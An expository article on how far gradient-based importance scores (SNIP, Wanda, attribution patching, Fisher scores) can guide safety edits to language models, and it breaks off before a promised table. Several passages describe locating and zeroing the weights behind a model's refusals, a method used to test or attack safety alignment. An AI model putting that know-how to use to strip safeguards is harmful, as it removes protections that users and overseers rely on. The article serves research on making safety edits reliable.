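# How far gradient importance scores can be trusted as a basis for safety edits to AI models

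## What importance scores are and how safety edits use them

An importance score estimates how much a chosen output of a neural network depends on one part of the network or of its input. AI safety researchers use these scores to decide which parts of a trained model to change. They rank the model's internal numbers by their importance for some behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, and then delete, lock or retrain the highest-ranked ones. Such a change, or a limit on which numbers may change, is a safety edit when it is meant to add, keep or remove a behaviour that affects safety.

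How well such an edit works depends heavily on which parts of the model are selected for editing. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe a software library of methods for repairing the safety of language models in *SafeTune*. They order one family of methods by how much of the model each edit changes, from the whole network down to single neurons and circuits. They note that narrower edits rely more on having found the right place.

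### Weights, loss and gradients

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through dozens of layers, and produces a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The multipliers are called weights, and training adjusts them. A small chat model has about seven billion weights.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the desired text. This loss is about 0.7 when the probability is 50% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. If the gradient is 2, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002.

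A weight matters for a behaviour to the extent that removing it would change that behaviour. The direct way to measure this is to remove one weight, run the model, put the weight back and repeat for the next, but a model with seven billion weights would need seven billion rounds of testing, which is impractical. Gradients take far less computation, because one forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the gradient for every weight at once. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison for inputs, noting that testing *d* features one at a time takes at least on the order of *d* runs, while gradients take one run or a few. A weight's importance score is its gradient multiplied by the proposed change to the weight, which predicts the effect of that change using a first-order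 Taylor approximation.

"Importance" has no settled definition. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the notion lacks rigorous mathematical support, and that people generally consider a feature important if removing it makes the prediction worse. But removal also does damage of its own, so it is hard to tell whether a worse prediction comes from the lost feature or from that damage. They discuss input features, but the same ambiguity affects weights. If a chat model stops refusing requests after a million of its weights are deleted, it may have lost its refusals in particular, or it may have lost its general ability to write coherent text.

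### Inputs, activations and weights

Gradients can score different kinds of objects. Their oldest use in deep learning is to score parts of the input. For an image classifier, the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel gives a heatmap, called a saliency map, that shows how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. For a chat model, the equivalent is a score for each word of a request.

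Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular text, so each run produces its own. Researchers often study them with activation patching, which means overwriting some activations with values saved from a different run and observing how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) mentions fast approximations such as attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the result without doing every overwrite.

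A model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, so a weight's importance score is usually an average over many examples. An edit to a weight applies to every later request.

Most of the classic criticism of gradient scores concerns saliency maps for inputs, whereas most safety edits use scores for weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recalls the main complaints: different methods can explain the same prediction in substantially different ways, some are insensitive to the model's parameters, and some react to input changes that have no effect on the model. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for making image models forget data, explicitly modeled what it named "weight saliency" on input saliency maps, and noted that saliency inside the model had been explored less.

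Still, the evidence on heatmaps does not settle whether weight scores can be trusted. A heatmap usually explains one prediction, while a weight score pools many examples, so some of the noise that spoils a single heatmap may average out. But weight scores are harder to check by eye. A person can notice that a heatmap highlights the sky instead of the bird, but can't spot a similar error by looking at seventy million selected weights.

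Studies of safety edits also differ in the size of the parts they select. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that look for a "safety region", a set of parts supposedly responsible for safe behaviour. These methods search among single weights, neurons (whole rows or columns of a weight matrix), consecutive layers, or the small matrices that LoRA, a low-compute retraining method, adds to a model. Some papers use "neuron" to mean a single weight.

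### The procedure in five steps

A researcher may want to find the weights that make a chat model refuse harmful requests. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern that much of the later work follows. It borrowed its importance scores from pruning, the practice of deleting superfluous weights to make a model smaller.

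1. Choose a loss that stands for the behaviour. Refusal is not a number, and gradients need one. Wei and colleagues pair each harmful request with a refusal and take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that refusal. Anything that raises this loss makes the refusal less likely. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, let the model write its own answer and have a second model, the judge, estimate the probability that the answer is safe. Because picking one definite word after another breaks the chain of derivatives, they replace each picked word with a weighted blend of possible words.

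2. Choose a calibration set, the examples on which to compute the scores. Wei and colleagues used 420 harmful instructions from a public collection called AdvBench, together with refusals that the model Llama-2-7B-chat had written in response. They prepared one version with the full refusals and another with only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". A further set of ordinary instructions let them score the same weights for general ability. Calibration sets tend to be small: the methods that Li and colleagues compared use between 100 and 2,000 examples.

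3. Compute the scores. The researcher runs the examples forward and backward through the model and combines the gradients into one number per weight. The SNIP score, for instance, is the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, averaged over the examples, and the Fisher score is the average squared gradient.

4. Keep the top fraction. In a model with seven billion weights, a cut-off of 1% selects seventy million. The result is a saliency mask, a list with a yes or a no for every weight. The cut-off is the researcher's choice, and so is the pool in which the weights compete: Wei and colleagues rank them within each row of a weight matrix, so that every row contributes the same share. They also try subtracting the weights that score highly for general ability, in order to isolate the ones that matter for refusal alone.

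5. Edit the model, using the mask to decide which weights to change or to protect.

Computing the scores requires access to the model's weights, so Qi and colleagues ran their experiments on openly available models. Editing the weights requires the same access.

The simplest edit is zeroing, which sets the selected weights to zero. Zeroing refusal weights serves as a test or an attack. Freezing keeps the selected weights fixed while further training changes the others. Seth and colleagues recount that when a company adapts a chat model to medical, legal or programming work, the training can weaken refusals even if the new data contains nothing harmful. Freezing is meant to prevent this. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) addresses the same problem and uses Fisher information to find the weights it should protect. Gentler methods let every weight change but restrict the direction of the change. *Rethinking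 LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes one that penalises the parts of an update that stray from the direction in which the original safety training moved the model.

A researcher can also retrain only the selected weights and freeze everything else. Qi and colleagues do this to teach refusal to models that lack it. For models that already refuse, they instead use the same scores to choose which weights to freeze.

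Unlearning removes particular data or knowledge from a trained model. One way to do this is dampening, which shrinks weights instead of setting them to zero. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) introduced it for image classifiers in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, because zeroing treats a weight whose importance is just above the cut-off the same as one far above it. Their method shrinks a weight more when it is more important for the data to be forgotten, relative to its importance for the training data as a whole.

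Fan and colleagues instead use a masked update, in which they train the model to forget but let only the selected weights change. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) makes explicit that the mask determines only which weights can change and leaves the training objective the same. *WAGLE* (2024) applies the idea of choosing weights for unlearning to language models.

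### Faithfulness, stability and specificity

A score is faithful to the degree that it predicts what happens when someone changes the scored part. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this testable by requiring the scores to match the observed effects of a stated family of interventions, within a stated tolerance. The choice of family matters because a score might predict the effect of zeroing one weight very well but be badly wrong about zeroing seventy million together. The paper also requires that training has prepared the model for the altered states used in the test. Ordinary chat models are unlikely to meet this condition when the alteration removes a hundredth of their weights.

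Every method may fail standards this strict. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no verdict, because any explanation is an approximation. For weight scores, a useful minimum test is the random-mask control, which applies the same edit to an equally large random set of weights. If that breaks refusal just as thoroughly, the scores were no better than random selection for choosing which weights to edit.

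Stability is how much the scores, or the parts they select, stay the same when the data, random seed or settings change. The usual measure is overlap, the number of items the selected sets share divided by the number that appear in any of them. If two masks each select 100 weights and have 50 in common, their overlap is 50/150, or one third.

Specificity is how much the selected parts matter for the target behaviour in particular, rather than for everything the model does. Barez and colleagues express it as the size of an intervention's effect on the target divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. For example, if zeroing some weights lowers the refusal rate by 0.6 and accuracy in arithmetic and translation by 0.1 each, the specificity for refusal is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

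Li and colleagues ask for nearly the same properties under other names: reliability, locality and "convergent identifiability", meaning that different sets of harmful requests should lead to the same region. Earlier studies, they found, had mostly checked reliability and locality to some extent and had left the agreement between datasets unverified. That gap matters because the properties can come apart:

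- Stable but not faithful: a ranking of weights by size alone never changes with the calibration set, and it contains no information about refusal.
- Faithful but not specific: a weight that the model needs for reading any English sentence rightly gets a high score for refusal, and deleting it ruins the model's recipes too.
- Specific but not stable: requests about fraud and requests about weapons could select different weights, each used only for refusing its own topic.

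Wei and colleagues observed this lack of specificity in practice: the weights with the highest safety scores were also responsible for much of the model's general ability, so they used subtraction.

### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

A part of a model is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the part alone can sustain the behaviour. Barez and colleagues measure both as fractions of the model's original performance. Necessity is the fraction lost after removing the part, and sufficiency is the fraction that remains after setting everything outside the part to neutral reference values. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests before the removal and 18% after it, the part's necessity is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. Barez and colleagues define these measures for activations, but the reasoning also applies to weights.

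Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits, adapted here to refusal. In the first, one component recognises harm and another words the apology. A refusal needs both, so each is necessary but not sufficient. In the second, either of two separate harm detectors can trigger a refusal, so each is sufficient but not necessary. A researcher who deletes one detector therefore sees no change and may wrongly conclude that it plays no role.

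Real networks contain something close to this second arrangement. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that do little until another component fails, then take over part of its work (about 70% in one measured case).

If zeroing the top-scoring weights destroys refusal, that is evidence that those weights are necessary for it. Freezing them to protect refusal during training requires something closer to sufficiency, because they must preserve refusal however training changes the other weights. A model whose refusal depends on the frozen weights could still lose it if training alters another part that refusal also needs, or creates a way to bypass the frozen weights.

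## First-order scores: what they measure and when they mislead

The SNIP score estimates how much the loss would change if someone set a single weight to zero. Write w for the weight's value, g for its gradient and h for its curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient itself changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero moves it by −w, and Taylor's theorem gives the effect of that move as a sum of terms:

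change in loss = −w·g + ½·w²·h + higher-order terms

If the loss were linear in w, the first term would equal the full change in loss. The SNIP score uses only the absolute value of that term, |w·g|.

When a researcher zeroes several weights at once, the sum gains an interaction term wᵢ·wⱼ·hᵢⱼ for every pair of weights, where hᵢⱼ measures how much changing one weight alters the gradient of the other. A mask of seventy million weights contains about 2.5 quadrillion pairs, and SNIP scores contain no information about their interactions.

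Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, reached the same formula by another route. They multiplied each weight w by a factor c, which is 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is removed. They then let c vary continuously and calculated how fast the loss changes with c at c = 1, instead of removing each weight in turn. By the chain rule, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) sets out, this rate equals w·g. In effect, the score takes the change in loss from shrinking a weight by a tiny percentage and scales it up to 100%.

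Lee and colleagues originally used the method to score networks before training, on a single batch of about 100 images, to decide which connections were worth training. They warned that overly large weights push a network's units into flat regions where gradients become uninformative, and they recommended choosing starting weights that avoid this. Someone scoring a finished chat model can't do that, because training has already set the weights.

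### Why the absolute value comes before the average

Suppose zeroing a weight would raise the loss by 1 on a request about fraud and lower it by 1 on a request about weapons. The plain average gives the weight a score of 0, as if it did nothing, while averaging the absolute values gives a score of 1.

The original SNIP method computes one gradient for the whole batch and then takes its absolute value, so gradients with opposite signs can cancel across examples. Wei and colleagues, who adapted SNIP to refusals, took the absolute value for each example. This matters particularly when a chat model is scored on its own answers. If answers are sampled from a model in proportion to their probabilities, the gradient of their log-probability is exactly zero on average, because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to one. The calibration set for Llama-2-7B-chat consisted of refusals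 that the same model had written, so plain averages could easily have been near zero even for very important weights.

The drawback is that the score loses its sign, so a high score may belong to a weight that supports refusal or to one that works against it. Zeroing a weight that works against refusal makes the model refuse more.

### Curvature can reverse the ranking

The dropped curvature term can be much larger than the term that the score keeps. Take two weights and assume that the loss has no higher-order terms:

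| | w | g | h | SNIP score | True change in loss when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 0.5 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.01 | −0.01 + 0.50 = +0.49 |
| Weight B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

B's SNIP score is ten times A's, yet deleting A changes the loss almost five times as much as deleting B does. If the loss is computed on refusals, deleting B lowers it, so a researcher who zeroed B to break refusal would make refusals more likely.

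Weight A sits near the bottom of a narrow valley, where the ground is almost level but the walls are steep. Training pushes weights downhill until the slope is small, so many weights in a trained model may well sit in such places, at least with respect to the training loss.

Pruning researchers knew about this long before SNIP. Among the older scores that Lee and colleagues list is w²·h/2, which is the curvature term. It gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0, much closer to the truth here. But the full table of curvatures and interactions for a model with seven billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and even the entries for single weights take a lot of compute to calculate exactly. Fisher scores, which use squared gradients, are a substitute that needs little compute.

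### Saturation, and the repair that needs a baseline

Gradient times input is a close relative of SNIP. It scores an input feature xᵢ of a model f as

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

which is the SNIP formula with an input in place of the weight and with the sign kept. It fails badly when the model's response has levelled off.

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. At an input of 10, its output is 0.99995 and its slope is about 0.000045, so the gradient-times-input score is about 0.0005. Setting the input to zero lowers the output to 0.5, a change of about 0.5, which is roughly a thousand times the score.

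A blatantly harmful request that the model refuses with 99.99% probability also adds very little to any weight's refusal score, because the gradient of −log p shrinks towards zero as the refusal probability p approaches 1. The average score therefore depends mostly on requests where refusal was less certain.

Integrated gradients repairs saturation by using the whole route instead of its end. It starts from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of the feature, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

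(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

For the sigmoid, this gives 0.5 with a baseline of 0, but only 0.007 with a baseline of 5, where the sigmoid has already levelled off. Both numbers are correct for their baselines, and the mathematics doesn't determine which baseline to use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several in common use, including all zeros, the average of the data, a random training example, and a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence. They argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to such choices and that researchers should report them.

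A baseline is easier to choose for weights because the edit suggests one. If the edit sets a weight to zero, the obvious baseline is zero, and if it halves the weight, the baseline is half the original value. For one weight at a time, the path average then equals the true change exactly. Later retraining has no such natural baseline, because nobody knows beforehand where training will move the weight.

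The other obstacle is computing time. Following a separate path for each of seven billion weights would be even slower than deleting them one by one. Shrinking all the weights together along a single path takes little computation, but the gradients then come from networks in which every weight has shrunk, while an edit to 1% of the weights leaves the rest unchanged.

### Redundancy

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers, max(1.0, 0.9). Only the first number affects the output when either changes slightly, so gradient times input gives the first a score of 1.0 and the second a score of 0. Yet removing the first number, by setting it to zero, lowers the output by only 0.1, a tenth of its score, because the model then outputs the second number.

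Integrated gradients doesn't help here. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1.0, 0.9), the first number is always larger, so it again gets all the credit. SHAP, another popular method, shares the credit better. It adds the features to the baseline in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. The first number contributes 1.0 if it is added first and 0.1 if it is added second, so it gets the average, 0.55. The second number gets the remaining 0.45.

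A chat model with two harm detectors could behave the same way if the weaker detector has an effect only when the stronger one is gone. A saliency mask would then include the stronger detector's weights but not the weaker one's, and zeroing the weights in the mask would hardly affect refusal.

Measuring the exact effect of removing each part on its own would not solve this. Removing the first number has an effect of 0.1 and removing the second has none, but removing both has an effect of 1.0. The other 0.9 comes from an interaction between the two numbers, which single-part measurements miss.

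### Layer-wise relevance propagation and attribution patching

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among the parts that produced it. In its simplest form, a unit j with relevance Rⱼ passes to each of its inputs i the share

Rⱼ · aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / (sum of a·w over all inputs to j)

where aᵢ is the input's activation and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects the two. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

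Wang and colleagues point out that a common version of LRP equals gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, if one ignores a small constant that prevents division by zero. Sarpong and Commey state this equivalence for networks that have no bias terms and use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. LRP differs from a plain gradient in transformers, the networks behind current chat models, because it has special rules for the other nonlinear steps they contain.

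Attribution patching applies the first-order idea to activations. Activation patching measures exactly how some output measure M changes when an activation a takes its value a′ from another prompt. Attribution patching estimates this change as

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

If a is a weight w and a′ is zero, the result is −w·g, the quantity behind SNIP. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every activation in the model, whereas exact patching would need a separate run for each one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

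Kramár and colleagues also found two ways attribution patching can miss important parts of a model. One is saturation in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word draws on earlier words. Attention weights come from a function much like the sigmoid, so the gradient can be nearly zero even when switching to the other prompt would completely change the attention. Recomputing that step exactly, and using gradients only for the later steps, fixes this.

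The other failure is cancellation within a single prompt. A part may push the output up directly and push it down through later layers by almost the same amount. The true effect is then a small difference between two large numbers, so a slight error in either can make the estimate much smaller than the true effect. Taking the absolute value for each example doesn't help, because the two effects have already cancelled. *AtP* addresses this by repeating the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results.

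Other repairs borrow from integrated gradients and from LRP. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts. This helps when the gradient at the starting point is exactly zero, as it is when M measures how far the output has moved from the unpatched one. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path between the prompts with one that adjusts to the gradients along the way. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with LRP's coefficients. It needs no additional passes, but it does require choosing suitable rules for each kind of layer.

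### Wanda, a comparison without gradients

Wanda scores a weight by its size multiplied by the size of the activations it acts on:

|w| · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of those activations over the calibration set. A weight of 0.1 that acts on activations of size 50 scores 5 and outranks a weight of 0.5 that acts on activations of size 2. Wei and colleagues computed it alongside SNIP and counted only activations from the refusals, leaving out those from the harmful requests.

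Wanda's score for a single weight is exactly how much the output of that weight's layer changes when the weight is zeroed. The score involves no Taylor approximation, so curvature and saturation later in the network cannot distort it. But it does not measure whether the rest of the model uses that change, so a weight that strongly affects the punctuation of a refusal can outrank one that helps trigger the refusal. Comparing SNIP with Wanda is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether the gradient adds anything.

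### How closely the estimates match exact patching

Most comparisons between first-order estimates and exact measurements concern activations, which researchers can group into a few hundred components and test one by one. Many use indirect object identification, a task in which a model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" with the right name.

Jafari and colleagues ran both kinds of patching on 100 such prompts in eight models, and agreement between the two varied widely. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation between estimate and measurement was 0.979 for the outputs of attention layers but 0.195 for the outputs of MLP layers, which process each word position separately. For GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs, the correlation was 0.006, but LRP's coefficients raised it to 0.956. Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison, was harder for both methods. Depending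 on the type of component, correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.47 for attribution patching and from 0.55 to 0.62 for the LRP version.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured errors instead of correlations, on 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. Attribution patching was off by between 7.41% and 68.65%. On nine combinations they also ran integrated gradients with ten steps, separately for each component, and its errors ranged from 3.16% to 63.91%. The improvement is uneven:

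| Model and task | Attribution patching | With integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.80% | 3.16% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65% | 63.91% |

The errors in the factual-recall rows are odd because integrated gradients, with enough steps, should reproduce the exact effect of patching a single component. Using only ten steps is probably not the reason, since a different multi-step method that also uses curvature produced almost the same errors (40.66% for Gemma and 64.41% for Pythia). That result also makes it risky to attribute the errors to curvature alone.

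Elsewhere, curvature does seem to be the main cause of error. Zhang and Wang found that it arises mostly in the layers after the patched component. Curvature measured across the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. As a warning sign, they propose the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. This ratio is 50 for weight A in the example above and 0 for weight B. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and most of those flags were false alarms.

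The rankings from first-order scores are more reliable than the individual scores. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, the 20 attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that attribution patching ranked highest included 19 of the true top 20. The head it missed ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, and the estimate was too small by a factor of 4.4. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching beat every other fast approximation they tried. They recommend using it to draw up a shortlist, then running exact tests in order of score.

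It is hard to predict where the method will work. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied it to two models that control robots from camera images and written commands. The correlation with exact patching was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of contrasting prompts also matters.

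Averaging over many examples does not necessarily remove the errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to recur in the same direction from prompt to prompt. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Because the errors are regular, they can be estimated and corrected. On factual recall, they measured some effects exactly, learned each component's typical error and reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. But the same correction increased the error by 52% for one model on the indirect-object task, apparently because the measured prompts were not representative. Weight scores are also averages, so a larger calibration set can reduce their noise but will not remove a consistent bias.

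The usual safeguard is to check each component individually, which a researcher can do for a shortlist of 20 attention heads but not for the seventy million weights in a saliency mask. The practical test is to edit all the weights together, and the result then also depends on how the edits interact.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proved that some attribution methods can be no better than guessing for certain questions about small changes to an input. One such question is whether a model would be more likely to approve a loan if the applicant's income were slightly higher. The user must answer yes or no from the attribution for income alone.

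The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

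There are two further assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about, as an all-black image or almost any training set does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, no rule for turning attributions into answers can beat guessing on all the models in the class. Formally,

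specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the rates of correct answers, in the worst case, when the true answer is yes and when it is no. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both.

The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model has both. With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs at two distant points. The function can rise or fall at x without changing that difference. So raising a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and a feature with zero attribution may still affect it.

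For the saturated sigmoid, integrated gradients gives the input of 10 a score of 0.5, although moving the input to 10.1 changes the output very little. The plain gradient is nearly zero, which correctly predicts the effect of this move, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always succeeds if the change is small enough. However, it is misleading about the effect of removing the input.

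The theorem describes a worst case among all possible networks, which may tell us little about the ones people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested the methods on 20 examples per network. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at identifying which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a negative result even for very simple functions of one group of correlated features, and finds that attributing the output to groups of features avoids the problem.

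The theorem shows that integrated gradients and SHAP cannot guarantee correct answers about small changes without further assumptions about the model. Some accounts overstate this result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity.

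The theorem is about functions of input features, so it doesn't directly cover weights. Its proof relies on being able to choose a function with almost any shape. The shape of the loss as a function of the weights depends on the network's architecture and the calibration set, so it may not be able to take every form the proof requires. SNIP also lacks completeness, because its scores are never negative and so can't add up to the change in loss when the loss falls.

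Zeroing a weight moves it all the way to the baseline, which is exactly the change that integrated gradients measures for a single weight. Freezing is closer to the situation in the theorem, because the further training it guards against usually moves each weight only a little. The plain gradient may therefore be a better guide to which weights to freeze than a path average that starts from zero.

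## Fisher scores: squared gradients as a measure of importance

A weight's Fisher score is the average of its squared gradient. It estimates how much the model's answers change when the weight moves slightly in either direction, whereas the SNIP score estimates the effect of deleting the weight. This makes the Fisher score a natural choice for deciding which weights to protect during further training, although some methods also use it to decide which to remove.

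The score is one entry in a larger table, the Fisher information matrix. Suppose a model gives probability p(y|x) to the answer y when the input is x, and let sᵢ be the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to weight i. The matrix has an entry for every pair of weights:

Fᵢⱼ = average of sᵢ·sⱼ, over inputs x and over answers y drawn from the model's own probabilities

The diagonal entries Fᵢᵢ are the averages of sᵢ², and these are the Fisher scores.

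The matrix predicts how far the model's answers shift when its weights change. The usual measure of such a shift is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. If each weight i moves by a small amount Δᵢ, then

KL divergence ≈ ½ · (sum of Fᵢⱼ·Δᵢ·Δⱼ over all i and j)

The Fisher matrix can also approximate the curvature of the loss, which SNIP scores leave out. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* when this approximation is accurate. For the usual loss of classifiers and language models, the curvature equals the Fisher matrix plus a remainder that is small when the model predicts its data well and zero when the fit is perfect.

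A Fisher score can identify the importance of a weight like weight A in the previous section, which had a gradient near zero and a curvature of 4. If a weight's gradient is +2 on half the examples and −2 on the other half, its average gradient is 0, but its Fisher score is 4 because the gradients are squared before they are averaged.

### What the diagonal leaves out

A chat model's full Fisher matrix is far too large to compute, so most methods keep only the diagonal and treat every other entry as zero. The resulting scores leave out how weights act together.

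Suppose two weights affect an output only through their sum, and all four entries of their Fisher matrix are 1. Raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged. The full matrix gives a divergence of 0, but the diagonal gives 0.01. Raising both by 0.1 gives 0.02 with the full matrix and 0.01 with the diagonal. If a thousand such weights all moved by the same amount, the diagonal would give a thousandth of the full matrix's value.

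Refusal may well depend on combinations of this kind. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 100 safe answers to compute a compressed Fisher matrix for each weight matrix in the model. A few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. A direction can combine millions of weights, so a list of single-weight scores can't describe it. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the diagonal with a single such direction, but it does so for image generators.

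### True and empirical scores

The definition above uses answers from the model. Many programs instead use the answers recorded in the data, which gives the "empirical Fisher". Despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not an estimate of the true Fisher, because the recorded answers do not follow the model's probabilities.

The difference is largest when the model is confident. A logit is the raw number that a model computes for each possible answer before it turns these numbers into probabilities. If the model gives an answer probability p, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that answer's logit is 1 − p when the answer occurs and −p when a different one does. If the data contain this answer, the empirical version squares the first number and gets (1 − p)². The true version averages over both outcomes:

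p·(1 − p)² + (1 − p)·p² = p·(1 − p)

| Probability of the recorded answer | Empirical | True |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |

At a probability of 0.99, the true value is 99 times the empirical one and equals the curvature of the loss with respect to the logit. In the simplest case, a weight's Fisher score is the squared logit gradient times the square of the weight's effect on the logit, so the same tiny factor scales every weight's score.

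Safety training aims to make the model refuse confidently, but the empirical Fisher score shrinks as confidence rises. For example, suppose a model refuses 99 of the 100 harmful requests in a calibration set with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.5. If a weight affects all 100 logits equally, the one uncertain request contributes 96% of the weight's empirical score but 20% of its true Fisher score. SNIP has a milder form of this problem because it doesn't square the gradient.

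Low scores for confident behaviour are accurate as long as the weights barely move, because a small change in the weights hardly affects a refusal with 99% probability. But fine-tuning can move the weights much further. If it lowers the refusal logit until the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.64. The formula above predicts 0.10 with the true score and 0.001 with the empirical one.

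Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one answer per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true score without extra computation. But the estimate is noisy when one behaviour is very likely. If the model refuses with probability 0.99, 99% of the true score comes from the 1% of answers that are not refusals, and a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A calibration set containing only the model's own refusals, like the one Wei and colleagues used for SNIP, would exclude those answers.

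*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already described the empirical Fisher as considerably less useful for approximating curvature. By 2019 it was so common that some papers called it "the Fisher". Its defenders argued that the two versions agree once a model fits its data well. Kunstner and colleagues answered that this holds only if the model can match the true distribution of answers and has enough data for its size, and that large networks rarely meet both conditions. In their small examples, the empirical Fisher could be badly wrong even for classifiers that were right at least 85% of the time.

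### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that learns a new task tends to lose its old ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, counters this by adding a penalty to the loss on the new task:

total loss = new loss + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value before the new training, Fᵢ is its Fisher score on the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from λ, the penalty is the KL formula without its off-diagonal terms, so it estimates how far the model's answers on the old task have drifted. EWC lets every weight change, but it penalizes changes more heavily for weights with higher scores. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.02λ to the loss if its score is 4, but only 0.00005λ if its score is 0.01.

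The original paper did not explain in detail how to compute the scores, and programmers filled the gap in different ways. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five of them on a network that learned five small image-classification tasks in turn. The results are averages over 30 runs:

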